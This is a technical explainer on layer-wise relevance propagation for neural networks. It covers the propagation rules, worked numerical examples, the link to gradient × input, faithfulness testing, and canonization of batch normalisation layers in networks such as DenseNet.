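# Layer-wise relevance propagation for networks with skip connections, normalisation and attention

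## How relevance propagation works and what it assumes about a network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a neural network. It starts from the network's score for one answer, such as the class "cat", and passes this score backwards through the layers until each input, such as a pixel in an image or a word in a sentence, has a share of it. This share is the input's relevance, which is positive if the input is evidence for the answer and negative if it is evidence against it. LRP takes one forward and one backward pass, so it needs far less computation than removing the inputs one at a time and rerunning the network for each.

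Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They defined it by the constraint that the total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer. Many formulas meet this constraint, and the ones they proposed suit a network in which each layer feeds only the next. Most networks built since then contain other parts. Skip connections carry a block's input around the block and add it to the block's output, normalisation layers rescale activations, and attention layers mix information from different positions using weights that depend on the input.

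### The basic rules

In a plain network, neuron $j$ multiplies each activation $a_i$ from the layer below by a weight $w_{ij}$, adds up the results together with a constant $b_j$ called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function $g$:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j, \qquad a_j = g(z_j).$$

The usual choice of $g$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. Suppose neuron $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$ from above. The most basic rule, LRP-0, divides $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions. Each lower neuron then adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds:

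$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

The recursion starts at the output, where the neuron under study gets its own score as relevance and all other output neurons get zero. Conservation is the requirement that the relevance entering a layer from above equals the relevance it passes down, so that every layer's total equals the score $f(x)$:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots$$

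Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method could spread the score evenly over all pixels, or give all of it to the first pixel, and still conserve relevance. Conservation is more useful as a check on the calculation, because a failure means that some relevance has been lost or added.

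LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly only if the biases are zero. Otherwise the inputs of neuron $j$ receive a total of $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. Take a neuron with contributions 4 and −1 and a bias of 1, so that $z = 4$. If relevance 6 arrives, the inputs get 6 and −1.5, a total of 4.5, and the bias absorbs the other 1.5. With a bias of −1, the same neuron has $z = 2$, and its inputs get 12 and −3, a total of 9, which is 3 more than arrived. Bach and colleagues suggested spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary.

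There is also a numerical problem. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the fractions become huge. The ε-rule therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The constant ε also absorbs relevance. For a neuron with positive $z_j$ and no bias, only the fraction $z_j/(z_j+\varepsilon)$ of its relevance passes to the layer below, so a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

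Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently. Write $[u]^+$ for the positive part of a number and $[u]^-$ for the size of its negative part. Leaving out biases, the αβ-rule normalises the two groups separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_{k}[a_{k} w_{kj}]^+} - \beta\,\frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_{k}[a_{k} w_{kj}]^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

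(Bach and colleagues wrote it with a plus sign and the condition $\alpha+\beta=1$, so the β of later papers is the negative of theirs.) The z+-rule is the case $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$, in which only positive contributions count. The γ-rule favours positive contributions by a degree that the user sets:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{k} a_{k}\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j.$$

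Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* that the γ-rule treats positive and negative contributions alike when γ = 0 and approaches the z+-rule as γ grows.

### An example with two layers

Consider a network with two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and no biases. Two hidden neurons and one output compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 1) = 3,$$
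$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2 + 3) = 1,$$
$$f = 2h_1 - h_2 = 6 - 1 = 5.$$

Under LRP-0, the output's relevance of 5 splits in the ratio 6 to −1, so $h_1$ receives 6 and $h_2$ receives −1. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 4 and −1 to $h_1$, which sum to 3, so the relevance of 6 at $h_1$ splits into 8 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. They contribute −2 and 3 to $h_2$, which sum to 1, so the relevance of −1 at $h_2$ splits into 2 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. The total relevance is 10 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$, which sum to the score of 5.

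| Rule | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 5.83 | −2.50 | 3.33 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 6.46 | −1.46 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 25 | −20 | 5 |
| z+-rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The ε-rule changes the denominators from 5, 3 and 1 to 6, 4 and 2. The hidden neurons get 5 and −0.83, and the inputs receive only two thirds of the score in total. The ε here is large to make this loss visible. In this example, the γ-rule doubles every positive weight. The contributions to the output become 12 and −1, those to $h_1$ become 8 and −1, and those to $h_2$ become −2 and 6, so the hidden neurons receive 5.45 and −0.45. The z+-rule gives $h_2$ no relevance because its contribution to the output is negative, and passes the whole 5 through $h_1$ to $x_1$.

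By contrast, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives 10 to $h_1$ and −5 to $h_2$, and then 25 and −20 to the inputs. The net total stays at 5, but the sum of absolute values triples at each layer, from 5 to 15 to 45. This may partly explain why the best setting has depended on depth. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

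### Deep Taylor decomposition

The original rules were justified mostly by their plausibility. Montavon and colleagues later derived some of them using a method they called deep Taylor decomposition. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus one term for each input, which is the slope with respect to that input times the input's difference from its reference value. If the reference point is a root, where the function is zero, only the input terms remain, and each can serve as that input's relevance. Finding a good root for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, so deep Taylor decomposition expands the relevance of each neuron separately, as a function of the activations in the layer below.

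The rule depends on where one looks for the root. ReLU activations are never negative, so the root should not contain negative values either. Montavon and colleagues leave the inputs with negative weights as they are and shrink the ones with positive weights until the neuron reaches zero, which gives the z+-rule. In the example, $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ reaches zero when $x_1$ falls from 2 to 0.5 and $x_2$ stays at 1. Multiplying the drop of 1.5 by the weight of 2 gives 3, the neuron's whole activation, so all the relevance goes to $x_1$. For inputs that can take any real value, the nearest root gives a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

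Deep Taylor decomposition requires biases that are zero or negative, and in deep networks it treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a nearly constant factor. It also requires every relevance to be positive or zero, which amounts to assuming that no input counts against the answer. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that this assumption did not hold for their tasks. Deep Taylor decomposition also covers only some settings of the αβ-rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives the others for ReLU networks, as the equilibrium of a two-player game on the network's graph.

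### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

Gradient × input is an older and simpler kind of explanation: multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, show how to read it as a propagation rule. Define the relevance of any neuron as $R_i = a_i\, \partial f/\partial a_i$. The chain rule links the derivatives in neighbouring layers:

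$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $a_i$ and writing $R_j/a_j$ for $\partial f/\partial a_j$ gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{a_i}{a_j}\, R_j.$$

For an active ReLU neuron, $a_j$ equals $z_j$ and the derivative $\partial a_j/\partial a_i$ equals $w_{ij}$, so the factor in front of $R_j$ is $a_i w_{ij}/z_j$, as in LRP-0. An inactive neuron has zero activation and zero derivative, so neither method sends anything through it. In the example, the slope of $f$ is 5 with respect to $x_1$ and −5 with respect to $x_2$. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs 2 and 1 gives the same 10 and −5 as before. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early proof that the two methods agree, provided the denominator includes the bias.

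Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions. They proved that the ε-rule amounts to gradient × input with the derivative $g'(z)$ at each nonlinearity replaced by the ratio $g(z)/z$. For ReLU the two are the same. For the hyperbolic tangent, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which is still a reasonable substitute for the derivative. But the sigmoid is 0.5 at $z=0$, so at $z=0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule gave no meaningful explanations in networks with sigmoids, and they suspected that this ratio was the cause.

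LRP-0's equivalence to gradient × input is something of a drawback, since gradient × input tends to be noisy in deep networks. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to attention, cites noisy gradients and low faithfulness as reasons to prefer custom rules. Even the ε-rule differs from the plain gradient. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it weakens the signal at neurons that are only just active, and counts this as an advantage. In the example, the ε-rule's factor is 3/4 at $h_1$ and 1/2 at $h_2$, while the plain gradient's is 1 at both. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) leans towards the gradient form because it has no denominator to stabilise, while an arbitrary ε can add noise or dampen the result.

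The link to gradients also makes LRP easy to program. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives a recipe for LRP-0 and the ε- and γ-rules. Each layer computes $z$ with the weights the chosen rule prescribes, then returns $z$ multiplied by the ratio of the true output to $z$. The program detaches this ratio, so the backward pass treats it as a constant. The network's output does not change, but the ordinary gradient routine now returns a modified gradient. Multiplying this gradient by the input gives the LRP relevances.

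### What the rules take for granted

Bach and colleagues stated the structure that their formulas need. Each neuron must have the form

$$a_j = g_j\Big(\sum_i h_{ij}(a_i)\Big),$$

a function of a sum in which every term depends on one input only. Linear layers, convolutions and sum-pooling all fit, and max-pooling fits as a limiting case. The choice of $g_j$ hardly matters, because once $R_j$ is known the rule divides it by the terms inside the sum. The formulas also presuppose that a layer's inputs all come from the layer directly below.

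Some components don't fit this form and need a rule of their own. A layer that multiplies two activations has no separate terms to compare, and Ancona and colleagues excluded such layers from their analysis. Early normalisation layers posed the same problem. Bach and colleagues proposed approximating them with a Taylor expansion, while Montavon and colleagues bypassed them when explaining CaffeNet and GoogleNet.

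A different trouble arises where a rule exists but its result depends on how the function is written. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formulated the principle at stake, implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical explanations. They offered a pair of such networks as a counterexample to LRP:

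$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, both networks return 1. If LRP leaves the bias out of the denominator, it assigns the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the left-hand network but 2 and −1 in the right-hand one. With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 assigns 3 and −1 in both. It is then the same as gradient × input, and the gradient does not depend on how the function is written. In ReLU networks, the objection therefore does not apply to LRP-0, but it does apply to the rules people use instead.

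The z+-rule is especially sensitive to changes to a network that don't affect its output. If we add two neurons to the worked example that both copy $x_2$, and connect them to the output with weights of 100 and −100, their contributions cancel. The output is still 5 for this input and is unchanged for every other. But the z+-rule counts only the positive contribution, so the relevance of $x_1$ falls from 5 to 0.28 and that of $x_2$ rises from 0 to 4.72. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a similar construction in the image classifier VGG19 to shift nearly all the relevance to image regions that have no connection to the output.

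Nobody would deliberately train a network with such a pair in it, and Pahde and colleagues observe that a method which follows messages through a network must by design reflect the network's structure. But the problem also occurs in ordinary models. Their main example is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel and can be merged into the layer next to it. The networks with and without the merge compute the same function but can receive different heatmaps.

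Finally, conservation can fail even when the calculation runs without an error. Gradient × input is defined for any differentiable layer, including one that multiplies two inputs. For $3 \times 4 = 12$, it assigns 12 to each factor, so the total is 24, twice the relevance the layer received. Ali and colleagues identified attention and layer normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics of the current input, as the two places where a transformer loses or gains relevance in this way.

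### How researchers test explanations

No one knows the true relevance of a pixel, so most comparisons between rules rely on faithfulness tests, which measure how the output changes when the input is altered. Bach and colleagues introduced the first such test for LRP, called pixel flipping, using handwritten digits with pixel values between −1 and 1. They reversed the sign of the most relevant pixels first and tracked the score of the correct digit. The score fell quickly, and threes turned into eights. It fell much more slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero. Later versions, often called deletion tests, replace pixels, image regions or words with a neutral value such as black or the image mean. Insertion tests start from an empty input and add the most relevant parts first, so a good explanation makes the score rise early.

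A common summary measure is the area between two perturbation curves. One curve shows the score as the tester removes the most relevant inputs first, and the other shows it as the tester removes the least relevant first. A larger area is better. In the worked example, the score is 5 with both inputs intact, −3 with $x_1$ set to zero, 8 with $x_2$ set to zero, and 0 with both set to zero. The curves are therefore 5, −3, 0 and 5, 8, 0, and the area between them is 5.5 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1.

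All five rules in the table get this same value of 5.5 because they all rank $x_1$ above $x_2$ and the test uses only the ranking. The test therefore cannot distinguish a relevance of 25 from one of 5. None of the rules reproduces the leave-one-out scores (the changes from removing a single input), which are 8 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$.

The replacement value also matters. Bach and colleagues warned that a grey box may hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the more basic objection that an image with replaced pixels may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They could not find an empirical test that separated the faults of an explanation from those of the model or the altered data, so they turned to axioms.

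Checking heatmaps against the outline of the object doesn't require altering the images, but it penalises heatmaps that mark blank areas, which can be real evidence. The open top of a 4, for example, is evidence that it isn't a 9. Pahde and colleagues found no consensus on which measure to use, and some measures conflict with each other. Explanation methods also often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

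## Batch normalisation: merging it into the neighbouring layer (2016–2023)

Normalisation layers make a network easier to train. The first kind that researchers fitted into LRP was local renormalisation, which divides each activation $x_k$ by a quantity that grows with the activations of nearby neurons:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + p\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{q}}.$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are fixed positive numbers, and the sum includes $x_k$ itself. A neighbour affects $y_k$ only through the divisor, so the basic rules give no way to calculate its share of the relevance.

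Bach and colleagues had suggested a Taylor expansion for such layers. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, worked one out and tested it. The natural reference point is an input in which neuron $k$ is active and all its neighbours are zero. At that point, however, a small change in a neighbour has no effect on $y_k$, so an expansion there would give the neighbours nothing. Binder and colleagues took the slopes at the actual input instead, which leads to

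$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1+p\,x_k^2)^{q}} \;-\; 2pq\sum_{j\neq k}\frac{x_k\,x_j^2}{\left(1+p\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{q+1}}.$$

The first term is the value $y_k$ would have without its neighbours, and it determines the share of $x_k$. Each neighbour has a term of the opposite sign, since its activity pushes $y_k$ towards zero. With $p=q=1$, $x_k=2$ and a single neighbour with activation 1, the layer's output is 2/6, or 0.33. The two terms are 0.40 and −0.11, so the approximation is 0.29, which is slightly low. Rescaling the terms to sum to one splits a relevance of 10 into 13.8 for $x_k$ and −3.8 for the neighbour. A simpler method treats the divisor as a constant and gives $x_k$ the whole 10.

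Binder and colleagues compared the two treatments in a deletion test that replaced deleted parts of the image with random colours. They measured the area under the score curve, where smaller is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the Taylor rule reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 when the other layers used the ε-rule with ε = 0.01, and from 56.13 to 53.82 when they used the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1. They then tested 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places, a collection of scenes. The table gives the area with the Taylor rule minus the area with the constant divisor, so a negative number means the Taylor rule did better.

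| Rule in the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε = 0.01 | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| ε-rule, ε = 100 | 8.47 | 5.34 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.29 | −0.39 |
| z+-rule | 1.98 | −1.06 |

The Taylor rule helped substantially with the two smaller values of ε and did little or nothing for the other settings. Binder and colleagues attributed this to smoothing, since a large ε suppresses small contributions and the αβ- and z+-rules produce smooth heatmaps anyway. Of the five settings, ε = 1 had the smallest area on both datasets and the z+-rule had the largest. The best treatment of the normalisation layer therefore depended on the rule used in the surrounding layers, as it has for batch normalisation.

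### Batch normalisation at test time

Later image classifiers mostly use batch normalisation. During training, this layer subtracts the average of the current batch of images from each channel and divides by the batch's standard deviation. It then multiplies by a learned scale $u$ and adds a learned shift $v$. At test time the layer uses a stored mean $\mu$ and a stored standard deviation $\sigma$, so it does the same thing to every image:

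$$\mathrm{BN}(z) = u\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma} + v = s z + t, \qquad s = \frac{u}{\sigma}, \quad t = v - s\mu.$$

(Most papers write γ and β for $u$ and $v$. These symbols are unrelated to the γ-rule and the αβ-rule.) This is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies and then adds a constant. It is much simpler than local renormalisation, where the divisor changes with the image, and it fits the form that Bach and colleagues required.

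Batch normalisation still causes trouble for LRP-0, mainly because the constant $t$ acts as a bias and receives part of the relevance. The layer's input gets the fraction $sz/(sz+t)$, which can be very large or negative if $sz$ and $t$ have opposite signs. For example, if a neuron has the value 10 and the layer simply subtracts the stored mean of 9, the output is 1. LRP-0 then turns a relevance of 1 at the output into 10 at the input and assigns −9 to the constant. A modern network may have dozens of such layers in a row, so the effect can compound.

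Bypassing the normalisation layers, as Montavon and colleagues did in older networks, passes their relevance down unchanged. This conserves relevance exactly, but the explanation ignores both the scale $s$ and the shift $t$. When a channel's $s$ is negative, a neuron that increases $z$ decreases the layer's output, yet it is still credited with a positive contribution.

Another option is to apply one of the usual rules to the layer unchanged. Several published rules perform poorly when used this way in widely used classifiers. With the z+-rule, for example, if $z$ is positive and $s$ is negative, the input makes no positive contribution and the rule cannot redistribute the relevance. The ε-rule works better, and its heatmaps have revealed training artefacts in MobileNet, a small classifier for phones, and artefacts of layer design in ResNet, a classifier with skip connections. A rule made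 specifically for batch normalisation has also done well in quantitative tests. But most users of LRP remove the layer by merging it into a neighbouring linear layer or convolution. This is the most common form of canonization, which means rewriting a network to suit the standard rules without changing its function.

### Why merging can change the explanation

A network with one linear layer and one batch normalisation layer is enough to show the effect. Let the inputs be $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, and let

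$$z = x_1 - x_2 = 1, \qquad y = -z + 3 = 2.$$

The normalisation has $s=-1$ and $t=3$. Merging the two layers gives the same function in one step, $y = -x_1 + x_2 + 3$. Let the relevance at the output be 2, the value of $y$.

Under LRP-0, the merge makes no difference, as the rule's equivalence to gradient × input implies. In the two-step version, the normalisation layer's input contributes −1 and its constant contributes 3, so $z$ receives −1. The linear layer has contributions 2 and −1, so this −1 splits into −2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. In the merged version, the contributions are −2, 1 and 3, and the shares follow directly. In the formula, the intermediate value $z$ cancels:

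$$\frac{x_i w_i}{z}\cdot\frac{s z}{y}\,R \;=\; \frac{x_i\,(s w_i)}{y}\,R.$$

The right-hand side is LRP-0 for a single layer with weights $s w_i$. The identity holds if $z$ is nonzero and the denominators include the biases. The ε-rule satisfies it only approximately, because its two-step version has an additional factor of $z/(z+\varepsilon)$ when $z$ is positive. With ε = 0.1, this factor is 0.91 in the example, but it would be 0.09 if $z$ were 0.01.

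The z+-rule behaves differently. If the program passes relevance unchanged through the normalisation layer, $z$ receives a relevance of 2, all of which goes to $x_1$, the only input with a positive contribution to $z$. In the merged layer, $x_1$ has weight −1 and only $x_2$ contributes positively, so $x_2$ receives all the relevance.

| Rule and treatment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
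| LRP-0, separate layers | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| LRP-0, merged layer | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| z+-rule, normalisation passed through | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| z+-rule, merged layer | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The merged version is clearly better in this case. Setting $x_1$ to zero raises $y$ from 2 to 4, while setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it to 1. So $x_2$ increases the output, but the unmerged version assigns the relevance to $x_1$, which decreases it. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* also mentions replacing the normalisation layer with a 1×1 convolution, which processes each pixel position separately. This keeps the two steps separate, so under the z+-rule the weight of −1 would block the relevance and neither input would receive any.

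In addition to a negative scale, the shifts can cause disagreement in networks that place the normalisation after the ReLU and before the next linear layer. Suppose two ReLU outputs are 2 and 1, the normalisation leaves the first unchanged and adds 3 to the second, and the next neuron sums the results to get 2 + 4 = 6. Under the z+-rule with unchanged pass-through, the two ReLU outputs receive relevance 2 and 4. After the merge, the 3 becomes part of the bias, so the contributions are 2 and 1 and the relevance shares become 4 and 2. The ranking reverses even though every weight and scale is positive. The pass-through version would even give relevance to a neuron with zero activation if the normalisation added a positive constant to it.

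The z+-rule gives the same result with and without merging if the normalisation directly follows the linear layer, its scale is positive, and the rule leaves out biases. Merging then multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same positive number, which cancels in the rule's ratios. The effect of merging therefore depends on how many channels have negative scales, where the normalisation layers are placed, and how the program handles biases.

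### The merged weights

Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, derived the merged weights for both orders. When batch normalisation follows a linear layer, each output neuron $j$ has its own constants, and substituting one formula into the other gives

$$s_j\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big) + t_j = \sum_i a_i\,(s_j w_{ij}) + (s_j b_j + t_j).$$

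The merged layer therefore has the weights and biases

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{u_j}{\sigma_j}\,w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = v_j + \frac{u_j}{\sigma_j}\,(b_j - \mu_j).$$

When batch normalisation comes before the linear layer, the constants belong to the input neurons instead:

$$\sum_i w_{ij}(s_i a_i + t_i) + b_j = \sum_i a_i\,(s_i w_{ij}) + \Big(b_j + \sum_i w_{ij} t_i\Big).$$

Now

$$w'_{ij} = \frac{u_i}{\sigma_i}\,w_{ij}, \qquad b'_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\Big(v_i - \frac{u_i\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\Big).$$

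The same formulas work for convolutions, with one pair $s,t$ for each channel. The program then sets the old normalisation layer to mean 0, variance 1, scale 1 and shift 0, so that it passes its input through unchanged. Software adds a small constant to the stored variance to prevent division by zero. The merge must include this constant in σ, and the program must then set it to zero in the old layer, or that layer will still shrink its input slightly. *Densenet canonizations*, a proposed addition to the LRP library Zennit, makes this correction.

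Convolutions cause an additional problem when the normalisation comes first. A convolution usually pads the image with a border of zeros so that its filter can reach the edges. The network adds these zeros after the normalisation, so they do not include the shift $t$. The bias formula is correct only if every position under the filter includes it. With a 3×3 filter of ones and $t=1$, the correct additional bias is 9 in the middle of the image, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner, so no single value works everywhere. The LRP code in *lrp_general6.py* solves this by running the original convolution on an artificial image that contains only the constants $t$, and using the result as a bias that varies with position. *Densenet canonizations* takes the same approach. The problem does not arise when the convolution comes first, because the normalisation then acts on the convolution's output.

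Guillemot and colleagues also suggested that normalisations whose constants differ between image positions could be included by first writing the convolution as a fully connected layer, with a separate weight for every pair of input and output positions. They did not test this, and it would take much more memory. For a 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32×32 grid, the number of weights would rise from 36,864 to about 4.3 billion, most of them zero. The method would still not cover layers that compute their statistics from the current input, such as local renormalisation or the layer normalisation in transformers, because the merged weights would change with every input.

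Some batch normalisation layers have no linear neighbour to merge with. The object detector YOLOv6 contains blocks with several parallel branches, one of which is just a batch normalisation layer. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applied the ε-rule to these isolated layers. In the first part of the detector, the paper instead merged all the linear operations of each block into one convolution. This is possible because the block adds up its branches, and a sum of linear operations is itself linear.

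### DenseNet and the thresholded ReLU

DenseNet is an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Most of these layers apply batch normalisation, then a ReLU, then a convolution. *How to add support to DenseNet from torchvision*, a discussion on Zennit's development page, explains why the usual merge fails. The output of one convolution goes to several later normalisation layers, each with its own scale and shift, so a merge into that convolution would have to use all of these constants at once. Normalisation cannot be merged into the convolution that follows it either, because there is a ReLU between them. The discussion suggests the ε-rule for the normalisation layers as a stopgap, which improves the heatmaps only slightly.

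A better solution is to swap the order of the normalisation and the ReLU. This requires a modified ReLU, $T$, that satisfies

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s x + t) = s\,T(x) + t$$

for every $x$. The normalisation then comes directly before the convolution, and the second pair of formulas above merges the two.

The definition of the ReLU determines what $T$ must be. When $sx+t$ is positive, the left-hand side is $sx+t$, so $T(x)$ must equal $x$. Otherwise the left-hand side is zero, so $T(x)$ must equal the value at which $sT+t$ is zero. That value is the threshold

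$$\theta = -\frac{t}{s} = \mu - \frac{v\sigma}{u}.$$

It remains to find where $sx+t$ is positive. If $s$ is positive, this is the case for $x>\theta$. If $s$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and it is the case for $x<\theta$. Therefore

$$T(x) = \begin{cases} \max(x,\theta) & \text{if } s>0,\\ \min(x,\theta) & \text{if } s<0. \end{cases}$$

The formula that Pahde and colleagues printed for negative scales appears to contain a sign error. The code in *lrp_general6.py* matches the derivation and, for a negative scale, keeps $x$ when $x$ is below the threshold.

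A numerical example shows why the direction of the inequality matters. Let $s=-2$ and $t=6$, so that $\theta=3$. For $x=1$, the original layers give ReLU(4) = 4. The modified ReLU leaves 1 unchanged, and −2 × 1 + 6 is also 4. For $x=5$, the original layers give ReLU(−4) = 0. The modified ReLU reduces 5 to 3, and −2 × 3 + 6 is also 0. With the inequality reversed, the two results would be 0 and −4, so the rewritten network would no longer compute the same function. Comparing the network's outputs before and after canonization can catch such mistakes.

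A channel whose scale is zero has no threshold, because its output is constant. *lrp_general6.py* stops with an error message if all the scales in a layer are zero.

The modified ReLU can also cause inactive neurons to receive relevance. An inactive neuron normally outputs zero and so receives none, but after the swap it outputs θ. Suppose $s=1$ and $t=-3$, so that $\theta=3$, and $x=1$. In the original network the neuron is off. In the rewritten one it outputs 3, and with a weight of 2 it contributes 6 to the next layer, where a bias of −6 cancels it. The z+-rule leaves out the bias and counts the 6 as a positive contribution. If the program passes relevance through the modified ReLU unchanged, as LRP usually does with activation functions, the inactive neuron will receive relevance that it would not have received in the original network. The standard rules may therefore not give a sensible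 explanation, even though the rewritten network computes the same function.

DenseNet also shows that canonization is not always unique. Within a block, the layers run normalisation, ReLU, convolution, normalisation, ReLU, convolution. The second normalisation can merge with the convolution directly before it in the ordinary way, or with the convolution after it using the modified ReLU. *Densenet canonizations* provides both versions, which compute the same function through different layers. Both remove the visible artefacts from the heatmaps, and the version that does the ordinary merges first seemed to score better. At the end of the network, an average-pooling layer stands between the last ReLU and the final linear layer. Averaging before or after an affine map gives the same result, so the normalisation can move past the pooling and merge with the linear layer.

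### Experiments on merging

Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with bypassing on two image datasets. On MNIST's handwritten digits, they trained fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, they trained a network with seven convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation, and it reached 93.8% accuracy. They judged the heatmaps by eye, looking for strong colour on the object's outline and none in the background.

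In the convolutional networks, merging helped more on harder images. On MNIST, the two treatments looked much the same, except that merging reduced the relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. On CIFAR-10, merging made the object stand out more from the background. The difference was small for a plane against a uniform sky of a very different colour, and much larger for frogs, horses and deer against varied backgrounds.

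The fully connected networks with batch normalisation gave unusable heatmaps under both treatments, even though they classified 97.4% and 98.3% of the digits correctly. The relevance covered the whole centre of the image, whatever the digit. A similar network without batch normalisation, with 97.8% accuracy, gave reasonable heatmaps. Guillemot and colleagues suspected that the problem was related to MNIST digits always being in the same place, but they did not test this on other data.

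This is weak evidence for merging. Guillemot and colleagues showed only a few examples and assumed that the background should be white, which isn't necessarily true. They acknowledged that a numerical measure would have made the comparison more reliable.

Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022) measured the benefits of canonization in *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability Via Model Canonization*, noting that earlier work had examined them only qualitatively. Canonization improved the explanations for both networks they tested, VGG-16 and ResNet18 with batch normalisation. These are two of the easiest networks to canonize, because each batch normalisation layer directly follows a convolution.

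By this time, merging was common practice. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) canonized its ResNets and VGG-16 models before applying a mixture of the ε-rule and the z+-rule, and cited Motzkus and colleagues for the improvement. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* also merged the layers. Both used the type of setup usual in the software library Zennit, in which different layers receive different rules and the convolutions mostly receive the z+-rule, the rule for which merging can matter most.

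Pahde and colleagues extended the measurements to more complicated networks. They wrote canonizations for VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and DenseNet, and for Relation Networks, which answer questions about pictures. They tested the image classifiers on ImageNet and on Pascal VOC, which contains photographs with labelled objects. They tested the question-answering model on CLEVR-XAI, which contains computer-generated scenes in which the objects relevant to each question are known. They scored several explanation methods before and after canonization for faithfulness, how well the heatmap matches the relevant object, and other properties.

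In these comparisons, the network computes the same function before and after the merge, so any difference in the scores must come from the explanation. In a faithfulness test, both versions give the same output for the same altered image, and only the order in which the tester removes the pixels can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to altered images still applies to the absolute scores, but it applies equally to both versions.

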